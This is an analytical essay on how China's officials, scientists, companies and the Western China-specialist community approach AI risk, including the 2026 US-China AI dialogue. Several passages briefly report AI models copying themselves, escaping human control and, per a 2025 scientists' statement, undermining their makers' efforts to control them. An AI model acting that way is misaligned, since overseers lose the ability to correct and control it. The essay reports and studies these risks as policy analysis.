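*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo carried in *The Straits Times*, finds that warnings of an AI doomsday seem remote and Western to many people in China. It attributes this partly to Chinese tradition, which it says treats AI as a part of nature. Chinese culture can't explain much of the optimism in the polls, because Indonesians and Thais gave Ipsos nearly the same answers as Chinese respondents in 2024.

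Kuo's other explanation is a belief that Beijing could stop a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and arresting the people responsible. People who reason this way have considered the danger but trust the state to contain it. A shutdown might well stop a misbehaving system in a Chinese data centre, but it would do much less to stop one that had copied itself to servers abroad or whose weights anyone could already download.

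### Scientists and the association they built

Some of China's leading scientists have publicly warned of catastrophic risk from AI. Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Zhang joined the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Western researchers in writing a paper on managing extreme AI risks. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

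Lao Mein had warned against relying on such statements, because Chinese scientists know which words Western colleagues like to hear. One check is whether they say the same things in Chinese to a Chinese audience. At least some of them do. Zeng discussed superintelligence in *People's Daily*, and Hong Yanqing wrote about existential risk in an official commentary.

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government body that Britain and the United States had set up to study dangerous models. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates more literally as "China AI development and safety research network", which puts development before safety and suggests a looser body than an association.

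Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied CnAISDA through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. They found that it was a coalition of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad. It launched at the Paris AI summit, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its members include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

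Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA doesn't appear to test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. They test for risks ranging from answers that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

The China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry, was the member that surprised them most. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and has done little work on AI. It may be there to provide administrative help, or to represent industry among people who worry about safety.

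Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the Party backs them mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. As an early test, they proposed watching whether China's leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and make concrete commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the conference, China announced a plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI. Neither the plan nor the proposal placed a duty on a Chinese laboratory, which fits Singer and colleagues' account of the Party's motives.

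Other official texts suggest more concern at home. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response. Brian Tse of Concordia AI points out that a national emergency plan lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan shows that the government is not ignoring AI's dangers, but the planners may have had in mind a wave of deepfakes rather than a model escaping human control.

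### What the companies promise and test

In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed commitments on AI safety. They promised to test their models, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw a strong similarity to the safeguards that Western developers had promised. The China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the CAC's testing standard, which has a long list of political violations, and that the companies probably meant safety in that standard's sense.

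The overlap shows that the companies use one word for both subjects, but not that they care only about the political one. A company that wants to sell chatbots in China has to help with the CAC's standard, whatever else it fears. The tests companies run when no regulator requires them are better evidence of what they care about.

Outsiders have had little evidence because the companies published so little. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. But companies may test without publishing. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for abilities such as hacking and copying themselves and had kept the results private. Secret tests can't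 reassure a foreign rival, even if they make the company more careful.

Several companies have since become more open, and Thorbecke lists what they did in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | What it did | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company | Whether a bad result would have stopped the release |
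| DeepSeek | Hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control | The model had been in use since the spring |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users who download the weights may be able to restore it |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages | Nobody can recall weights once they are public |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its newest model and kept a stronger version closed | It also has commercial reasons to keep its best model closed |

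The steps taken by Moonshot and Zhipu are the strongest evidence of concern, because a company can lose users by releasing a model later or making it less capable. But a company can also pursue a technology it fears. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that self-improving AI will need international cooperation to keep the whole world safe, yet Zhipu wants its next model to train itself.

### The Party's own safety

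Evidence that Chinese officials are concerned about AI does not establish what they are afraid of. The China Media Project warned in 2025 that the Party's idea of AI safety includes the security of its own rule. It also pointed out that some Western writers on AI risk count the strengthening of authoritarian governments among the possible catastrophes, because AI could help them control information and public opinion. Those writers would see a Chinese chatbot that meets the CAC's definition of safety by passing its political tests as adding slightly to the danger.

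Chinese officials who warn about AI risk may not be mainly worried about loss of control. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political threats from hostile forces first among six categories of risk, and he also pointed to American models as a cyber threat. In both cases the danger comes from people who use AI against China. A Western researcher who saw only a headline about the essay might have thought Chen shared their concern about loss of control. However, his priorities reflect his job, and the science ministry would probably have ranked the risks differently.

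In a 2026 account, the analyst Channing Lee describes a debate in China between control and speed. This framing is more useful than asking whether "China" worries about AI, because it allows for officials who want different things. It also suggests that an advocate of stricter safety rules in Beijing would only have to persuade officials, who already believe in control, that an advanced model could threaten that control.

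Thorbecke makes the related point that even officials who dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that could weaken the Party's control. The Party's interest in its own survival might then lead it to adopt some of the rules a Western safety researcher would recommend, such as requiring a reliable way to shut a system down.

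Concerns about political control and catastrophic risk don't always lead to the same rules. A censor would see no threat to the Party in a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen, even if its developers were using it in a laboratory to build a more dangerous successor. Officials may also want to control AI partly so they can use it for surveillance, which would make them eager for more capable systems.

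### The autumn of 2026

Both sides of this argument can cite the diplomacy of that autumn. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with the remark about fearmongering. Lim (2026) calls it a sharp rebuke in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. In the same sentence, Guo also condemned "confrontation and vicious competition" and said that these and fearmongering would hamper global governance of AI. In the *Global Times* article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University complained that Washington's fixation on containing China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside.

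Six days later, on 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. But according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"), Bessent wanted the two countries to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and hackers who work for no government.

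Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they will also speed up work on military crisis communications. It describes the summit as lacking major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups the summit created.

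The White House called the two governments' dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its English text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A reader who didn't know this might conclude from the American text that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about machines far beyond human ability, but nothing in the Chinese text supports that.

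Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Using the channel to report escaped AI agents would be a real step towards managing loss of control, but the two sides might use it only for cyberattacks, as an ordinary tool of diplomacy.

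American officials also had reservations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If the dialogue achieves little, American reluctance will be a possible reason, along with China's attitude to risk.

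Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already used nearly the same words, so Xi was repeating an established position, although it carries more weight when he says it to an American president. The statement may also be an answer to Western fears about loss of control.

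"Human control" also has a narrower military meaning. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the Shenzhen agreement in similar terms, saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Keeping a person in charge of a missile launch would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model. Xi's sentence is broad enough to cover both kinds of control, and neither government has published anything that shows which he meant.

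China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue on AI took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That was before the summit formally established the new dialogue, so whether it has met yet depends on whether the September talks count. Those talks also explain why both governments then spoke of the "next exchange", due in November.

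By early December neither government had announced that this second exchange had taken place, though officials may have met privately. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither the official Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned a session. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. A week later Thorbecke wrote that important safety talks "were supposed to take place" around the summit, and found only the single line about human control in China's account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December,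 at the G20 summit in Miami.

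## How China specialists entered AI-risk research

Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese views of AI risk has come from a few translators and researchers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses in *China-related AI safety and governance* that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time in 2021 on improving coordination between China and the West on AI safety. It reached that figure by assuming that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them worked on China.

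### Translators and journalists

A note in the English version of the State Council's 2017 AI plan names four translators: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. DigiChina, then a new project at the think tank New America, published their work as the first complete English translation. It freed people who couldn't read Chinese from relying on press summaries and let those who could check the translators' choices, as Wei Dai did with *anquan*.

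In June 2018 a fund linked to Harvard and MIT gave DigiChina $250,000. The announcement, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, said that international discussions of China's AI policies often took place "in a vacuum". DigiChina has since moved to Stanford and now gets most of its money from the Ford Foundation.

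Jeffrey Ding, who was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa, started the ChinAI newsletter in 2018. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that he had come across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government think tank. Few Western analysts had read it, so he translated sections and emailed them to colleagues. The emails grew into the weekly newsletter.

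The fourteenth issue was a translation of a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compared him to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Western thinking about AI risk. More than four years before ChatGPT's release, subscribers could learn that a prominent Chinese thinker took the subject seriously.

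CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. It translates Chinese documents that newspapers don't cover, such as the standard for how companies should test their chatbots.

ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider started as a podcast in the late 2010s, publishes translations, reporting and interviews, and sells subscriptions. It also shows readers how Chinese commentators see the AI-risk community. Its *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates a commentator who traces Dario Amodei's position to effective altruism. The commentator thinks Amodei believes highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, although his company has adopted an American narrative about competition with China. This reading of Amodei is more careful than the foreign ministry's charge of fearmongering.

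### Research posts in the West

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded, made Ding the China lead of its AI governance programme while he was a graduate student. Ding read Chinese, and the post let him work among people writing about superintelligence. FHI also published his index of Chinese capability. In 2019 he spoke at an effective altruism conference in London, drawing on more than 70 issues of his newsletter. Helen Toner spent time in Beijing as an affiliate of the programme before she joined CSET. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021 and later published Fynn Heide's analysis of the Politburo's sentence on general AI. FHI closed in 2024.

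Qian studies Chinese ideas about AGI at the Oxford China Policy Lab, a newer group. Some AI policy groups have also begun their own research on China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* uses public sources to list government-linked Chinese bodies that do the same work as the British and American safety institutes, and suggests what to discuss with each. An American official could use the list to decide which bodies to contact.

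The Carnegie Endowment was an established foreign-policy institution that took up AI, and its specialists in Chinese AI include Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI risk by researchers from many countries, lists Singer among its experts, along with Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. China specialists therefore now help write one of the field's main reference works, although most of it is not about China.

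Other critics, from outside AI-risk research, raised similar objections. At the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak launched a series of essays by outside experts. They worried that companies were using the "AI arms race" to resist regulation and antitrust cases. The first essay was by Alexandria Williams, a journalist who had worked for a Chinese technology firm and then reported on Chinese technology from Kenya.

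### Concordia AI in Beijing

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, one of the main English-language sources on AI safety in China, around 2020. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had previously worked on deep learning hardware at Tsinghua University, studied AI governance as a GovAI affiliate and advised OpenAI on the release of GPT-2. Concordia therefore came partly from the same Western community that reads its work.

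Concordia AI publishes annual reports and a newsletter, tests models and helps Chinese companies write safety frameworks. The newsletter's first issue, *AI Safety in China #1*, described a draft AI law that Chinese scholars had published in August 2023. The draft would have required companies to get a government permit to develop the riskiest kinds of AI. To get one, they would have had to show they could control the system. The draft had no legal force, but Western readers could see that Chinese legal scholars were considering licences for dangerous AI. Concordia also led the draft's translation into English for DigiChina.

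The same issue covers a forum that Concordia co-hosted in Beijing in June 2023, where Sam Altman of OpenAI called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks. Less than a month earlier, he had warned the US Senate that regulation might let China make faster progress. He may have believed both, but anyone who heard only one would have misjudged his view of China.

Concordia AI continues to report developments that get little coverage in the general press. A brief of 29 October 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, argues that China's new export controls on AI do not mean the end of open-weight models. The argument is relevant to anyone who would see such controls as a sign of a secret race to AGI.

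### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials can sometimes discuss subjects that governments won't. Diplomats call such a meeting Track 2 if everyone attends in a private capacity, and Track 1.5 if some serving officials take part. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) counted eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two were mainly about the risks of the most advanced models.

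The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. The non-profit Safe AI Forum, which Heide co-founded, organises them. The participants publish short statements, including the "red lines" agreed in Beijing in 2024. In Shanghai in 2025 they agreed that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. These statements show what senior Chinese scientists are willing to sign, which is firmer evidence than a quotation from an interview.

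The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the scientists' proposals practical even between governments that distrust each other, because the proposals were unlikely to strengthen China's military or give away secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) put more weight on the risk that technical help with safety would also improve Chinese models. It suggested that topics such as risk management and incident reporting might be safer. It also argued that American experts should get to know Chinese ones before cooperation becomes urgent. In September 2026 the two governments chose incident reporting for their first AI channel, but there is no public evidence that they took the idea from RAND or the scientists.

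### The argument over outreach in Chinese

Todd and Tse (2018) made the 80,000 Hours call for China specialists in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. But in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Benjamin Todd (2018) argued against bringing the movement's writings to China quickly. He feared that a bad first impression would last for years, and that in China it could also bring censorship.

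His examples show how hard translation was. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Todd wanted people who knew both China and the movement to build a community of around 100 through personal contact before writing anything for the public. They might then quote Mozi, an ancient Chinese philosopher who advocated universal concern, instead of Peter Singer.

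One commenter replied that this was an argument against publicity more than against translation, since a small discussion group also needs something to read. Someone with experience of the movement in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd. Two introductory books had been published in German while the more advanced material stayed in English, and journalists kept treating the movement as a scheme for donating to charity.

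A later critic complained that Todd's caution had delayed most translation into Chinese for many years, and called him, apparently sarcastically, the community's most influential China expert. The complaint is plausible, but nobody knows how many translations people would otherwise have made, or whether the authorities would have tolerated them. The delay also affected effective altruism more than the idea of AI risk. *Superintelligence* was already available in Chinese, and Gao Wen and his co-authors drew on it in their 2021 paper on AGI's dangers. In 2022 Concordia finished a series of lectures on alignment by Western researchers, and translated some of the researchers' work to advertise the series.

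The caution has since eased for books. The China & Global Priorities Group, posting as gpcn, reported Chinese editions of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but still advised against broad outreach. 80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, now suggests translating AI publications as a career.

The community has also tried to educate itself. Ding, Tse and two colleagues wrote a syllabus on AI and China, which FHI published in 2020. The China & Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion course in 2023, and *China x AI Reference List* (Siddiqui, 2024) expanded the course readings into a longer guide. The volunteers who compiled the guide had backgrounds in China studies, and none was Chinese. They warned readers without Chinese against forming strong views from a few English sources, and explained that machine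 translation can't show why a party-state document uses one word instead of another. Official English versions also sometimes differ from the Chinese.

Fellowships take longer to produce specialists but give them paid time for research. Kristy Loke, who co-wrote the Wire China essay on whether China is racing, has studied China's AI governance on a fellowship from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Concordia has run a fellowship on AI safety inside China.

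### Whether anyone changed their mind

Few AI-risk writers have publicly withdrawn a claim about China because of specialist work. In the clearest case, a minor one, a LessWrong user who had announced that China had put AGI in its Five-Year Plan accepted a correction after a commenter cited an article on how to translate the Chinese term.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, is a better-known example. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, he heard people, including technical staff at leading AI companies, argue from the assumption that China would never slow down. After interviewing Tse, he told listeners that anyone who used China to justify recklessness should carry the burden of proof. He already doubted the assumption, so this was more a change of emphasis than a retraction. Labenz also said he had never been to China, and he was relying mostly on one guest whose organisation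 exists to promote cooperation on safety.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made his remark about shared safety risks after reading a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of about 20 models, to which Concordia's staff had contributed. Chinese safety research had therefore impressed him. In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic said it hoped for talks on safety, but it mainly recommended keeping Chinese laboratories from getting advanced chips.

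That paper is also the best-documented case of specialist work having no visible effect. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding complains that the paper repeats assumptions he had disputed in January 2025, when Amodei published an earlier version of the argument. One is that China would put AI to use faster than the United States if the two countries' models were equally good. Ding replies that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's armed forces use civilian technology less efficiently than America's. He also doubts that the world will split between American and Chinese AI, because the American company Perplexity already offers subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

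Ding partly agrees with another claim in Anthropic's paper, that the Party would have had first access to any Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. China has rules on reporting software flaws to the government, but Ding cites a study that found it unclear whom they cover and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting. China specialists can help most with questions like this, where the answer depends on how a Chinese regulation is worded and enforced.

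Much of Ding's criticism is about AI itself. He jokes that AGI is always two years away and argues that a general technology takes decades to transform an army. One of his readers objected that he had dismissed the possibility of very fast progress. The joke now looks wrong because AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, although armies may still adopt it slowly. Anthropic could therefore reject his timeline without ignoring any expertise on China, but it would still have to answer his figures on Chinese adoption.

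Leopold Aschenbrenner had even less excuse for leaving out China specialists, because DigiChina, ChinAI and CSET had all been publishing for at least five years when he wrote *Situational Awareness*.

### A small circle with few funders

The same people repeatedly appear under different institutional names. Ng has worked for Concordia, is an affiliate of an Oxford AI governance institute and previously worked with a professor at Peking University. Jason Zhou is a researcher at Concordia and has also published with DigiChina. Siddiqui, Loke, Ding and five others wrote the 2025 Oxford paper *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. Concordia has briefed Google DeepMind, Brookings and more than ten other organisations on its findings, so if several of them later agree about China, they may all be relying on Concordia's findings.

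| Group | Began | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | 2017 | The Ford Foundation; earlier, the fund linked to Harvard and MIT |
| ChinAI | 2018 | Readers who choose to pay |
| GovAI | 2018, at Oxford | Donors including Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | 2019 | Open Philanthropy's founding grant, and other donors since |
| Concordia AI | About 2020 | Includes consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore |
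| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | Donors to the Safe AI Forum |

Open Philanthropy has also supported FHI and 80,000 Hours. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe might prefer to pay for research showing that Chinese scientists fear one too. So far, the researchers it funds have not all taken the same view. CSET has published opposing opinions on how to translate the Chinese term for AGI, and William Hannas and his colleagues there are among the analysts most convinced that China wants AGI. Ding worries more about AI companies as employers, and writes that many people who could criticise Anthropic's paper well now work for the company or hope to. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the company, reports that Anthropic advertised for several geopolitical analysts in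 March and April. New staff could correct the company's claims about China or help it present them better.

Researchers inside China also have to protect their access. Concordia says it takes no government money, and it discloses its consulting fees as a potential conflict of interest. Tse also belongs to the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and advises the country's main AI conference, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Those posts let him hear things outsiders don't, but he could lose them by offending the wrong people. Concordia does publish unwelcome results, such as its May 2026 finding that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. But criticising models is safer in Beijing than criticising the Party, so Concordia's reports are better evidence about laboratories than about the leadership's motives.

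Chinese and Western governments have made the work harder. In March 2021 Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, and barred the people it named from travelling to China. American authorities have increased scrutiny of Chinese researchers, and since 2020 Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI. Toner has warned that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals can make it harder to get an American security clearance. Young analysts may therefore have to choose between knowing China well and advising Washington on it, although the US government's Boren Awards still list China as a preferred place to study.

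## What specialist knowledge of China can and cannot settle

Critics of AI-risk writing usually conclude that its writers should listen to people who know China. Ben Millwood gives similar advice in *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*. The advice is sound if the question is really about China and specialists know things that other careful readers don't, broadly agree with one another, and make reliable judgements. These conditions hold for only some questions.

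### How specialists weigh a Chinese text

Specialists have the clearest advantage in reading the Communist Party's own writing. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, explains that officials argue in internal documents (*neibu*, 内部), while open ones (*gongkai*, 公开) present what the leaders have settled. Leaders often sum up a decision in a fixed phrase, or *tifa* (提法), which officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. A small change in wording can therefore signal a new policy. In 2013, for example, leaders began calling the role of markets in allocating resources "decisive" instead of "fundamental", a change that a reader who didn't know the old phrase would have missed.

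Wang gives the most weight to texts that the leadership has approved collectively. A report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, goes through several thousand suggested revisions. CSIS considers it arguably the most authoritative document in the party-state.

| Text | Weight as evidence of what the leadership wants | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report or five-year plan | Highest, because the leaders approve it together | The 2026 clause on exploring paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
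| Speech by Xi | Very high, because officials must keep Party documents consistent with his speeches | His Shanghai speech of July 2026 |
| Ministry notice or plan | Moderate, and mostly limited to the ministry's own field | The January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing |
| Newspaper commentary | High for a *People's Daily* editorial, much lower for most others | The *Global Times* editorial against Amodei |
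| Article signed by a scholar or official | Low to moderate, as one person's view | Zeng Yi's conversation in *People's Daily* |

A law is hard to place in this ranking because it shows what companies must do now, while a speech by Xi may be a better guide to where policy is heading.

A directive's authority is also different from its precision. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* sorts nearly 5,000 central directives into three types and finds that some set firm limits for local officials, while others leave them to work out what to do. The clause on *tongyong rengong zhineng* has very high authority but is very imprecise.

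A text's rank can also hint at the government's priorities. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official documents, lists two from the autumn of 2026. The standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework in September, and in October the General Office of the State Council, a much higher body, issued opinions on protecting employment as AI spreads. The government had probably got further with instructing officials about jobs than about loss of control, but this doesn't mean that it considers unemployment the greater danger. Employment policy needs many ministries and provinces to act, while the framework is mostly advice for developers.

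Specialists don't entirely agree on the ranking. *People's Daily* publishes commentaries on foreign affairs under the name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), the China scholar Michael Swaine first classed these commentaries as "quasi-authoritative" and later as, at best, prominent non-authoritative sources. Wang still calls them authoritative, though often alarmist.

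*Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* quotes Alice Miller, who analysed Chinese media for American intelligence, as saying that nothing in the *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial venture. The foreign ministry's remark about fearmongering is therefore much better evidence of Beijing's position than the newspaper's attack on Amodei's "Cold War playbook".

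The intended reader matters too. The Lowy Institute describes Zhong Sheng articles that appeal to developing countries and try to isolate the United States diplomatically. Specialists usually learn more from a Chinese text addressed to the officials who have to carry it out. But Chinese readers are also an audience for propaganda. A Chinese-language white paper on the 2018 trade dispute had 88 footnotes, the vast majority of which referred to foreign experts critical of American trade policy. A Chinese document may likewise quote Western warnings about AI to support a position its drafters already held.

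### What silence shows

A missing phrase is informative when officials would normally have used it. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping's allies declared that "peace and development" were the theme of the times, a break with Mao's view that the world was in an age of war and revolution. The phrase did not appear in a Party Congress report until 1987, and Wang links the delay to a continuing dispute among the leaders. Officials who fail to repeat a leader's new phrase may be resisting it, since open opposition is very rare.

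Most silences about AGI are less informative, because nobody was obliged to mention it. The more likely a text would be to mention AGI if it were a national goal, the more its silence should lower an analyst's estimate that it is one. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leadership has made AGI a national goal, and is sure that officials would announce such a goal only if it existed. If *m* is the chance that a text would mention a real goal, the analyst's estimate after finding no mention should be (1 − *m*) ÷ (2 − *m*). The values of *m* below are invented.

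| Text that doesn't mention the goal | Chance of a mention if the goal were real (*m*) | Estimate after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report | 80% | 17% |
| Summary of one Politburo study session | 30% | 41% |
| Any public text, if the goal were secret | 5% | 49% |

Given these numbers, the absence of AGI from the summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session is weak evidence, and silence about a secret programme is almost no evidence. The next Party Congress, due in 2027, will be a better test.

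Comparing two versions of a document is often more useful than looking at what one version leaves out, because the drafters had the earlier wording and didn't keep it. The removal of the sentence on deceptive and self-copying AI from the chatbot-testing rules is therefore more informative than most omissions, though it doesn't show why the drafters cut it.

Counting words is a poor substitute for either method. Foreign analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and some concluded that it had gained importance over other policies. Wang rejects this reasoning and cites a Party newspaper that criticised the same habit in 2012. The objection also applies to the current Five-Year Plan's 52 mentions of AI, up from six, although such a large increase is hard to dismiss completely.

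None of these methods gives specialists access to the internal debate. Wang reports that foreigners have lost access to archives and policymaking institutions under Xi, and that a 2021 law restricts the data people can send abroad. Specialists can therefore say a lot about what the Party has announced but much less about who argued against it or what would change their minds.

### Disagreements over facts, inferences and policy

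Specialists can disagree because they have different information, because they draw different conclusions from the same information, or because they want different things.

| Disagreement | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How many advanced chips Chinese laboratories can use | Sales records, company filings and surveys of data centres |
| Inference | Whether officials who write *tongyong rengong zhineng* mean AGI | The programmes and budgets that follow |
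| Policy | Whether Washington should tighten chip controls | Evidence of their effects, and a decision about which risks to accept |

The argument over AGI is mostly about what to infer from the documents. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that readers shouldn't get "hung up on psycholinguistic nuances", yet they also see major differences between the Chinese and Western approaches to AI. Their critics have read many of the same documents. Another translation is unlikely to end the dispute, but a large state programme to build human-level AI would.

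Knowledge of China is only part of what people need to settle policy disputes. Two specialists may agree about Beijing's aims and still disagree about chip controls, because one is more afraid of Chinese military power and the other of an uncontrolled race. Their expertise on China doesn't give either of them special authority to decide which danger matters more.

Wide agreement among experts can also weaken when new evidence appears. Thompson writes that several experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories were putting much money or computing power into AGI, and that this certainty is now fading. The leaked minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting are part of the reason, but they undermine the claim about laboratories much more than the claim about the government. An analyst who accepted both claims on the same experts' word now has to assess them separately.

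### Who gets heard

The media select which specialists, and which of their views, the public hears. Thompson chose the most interesting parts of his interviews with a dozen people, as any journalist would. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), the psychologist describes a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects little to change. Tetlock thinks the producer will invite the first. An expert who says China is racing to AGI has the same advantage over one who describes provincial subsidies.

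The Chinese people whom foreign analysts hear from are also a selected group. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer Afra Wang interviews H, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, whom she met while touring China with American technology writers. H reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong. He knows things that many China specialists don't, such as how much Chinese AI depends on a huge workforce of network engineers and data-centre builders. He also says that people in Chinese AI misread America, for example by concluding too early that Meta's AI was finished. But an engineer who never talks to foreigners might see these things differently, and Wang acknowledges the limits of relying on one person's account.

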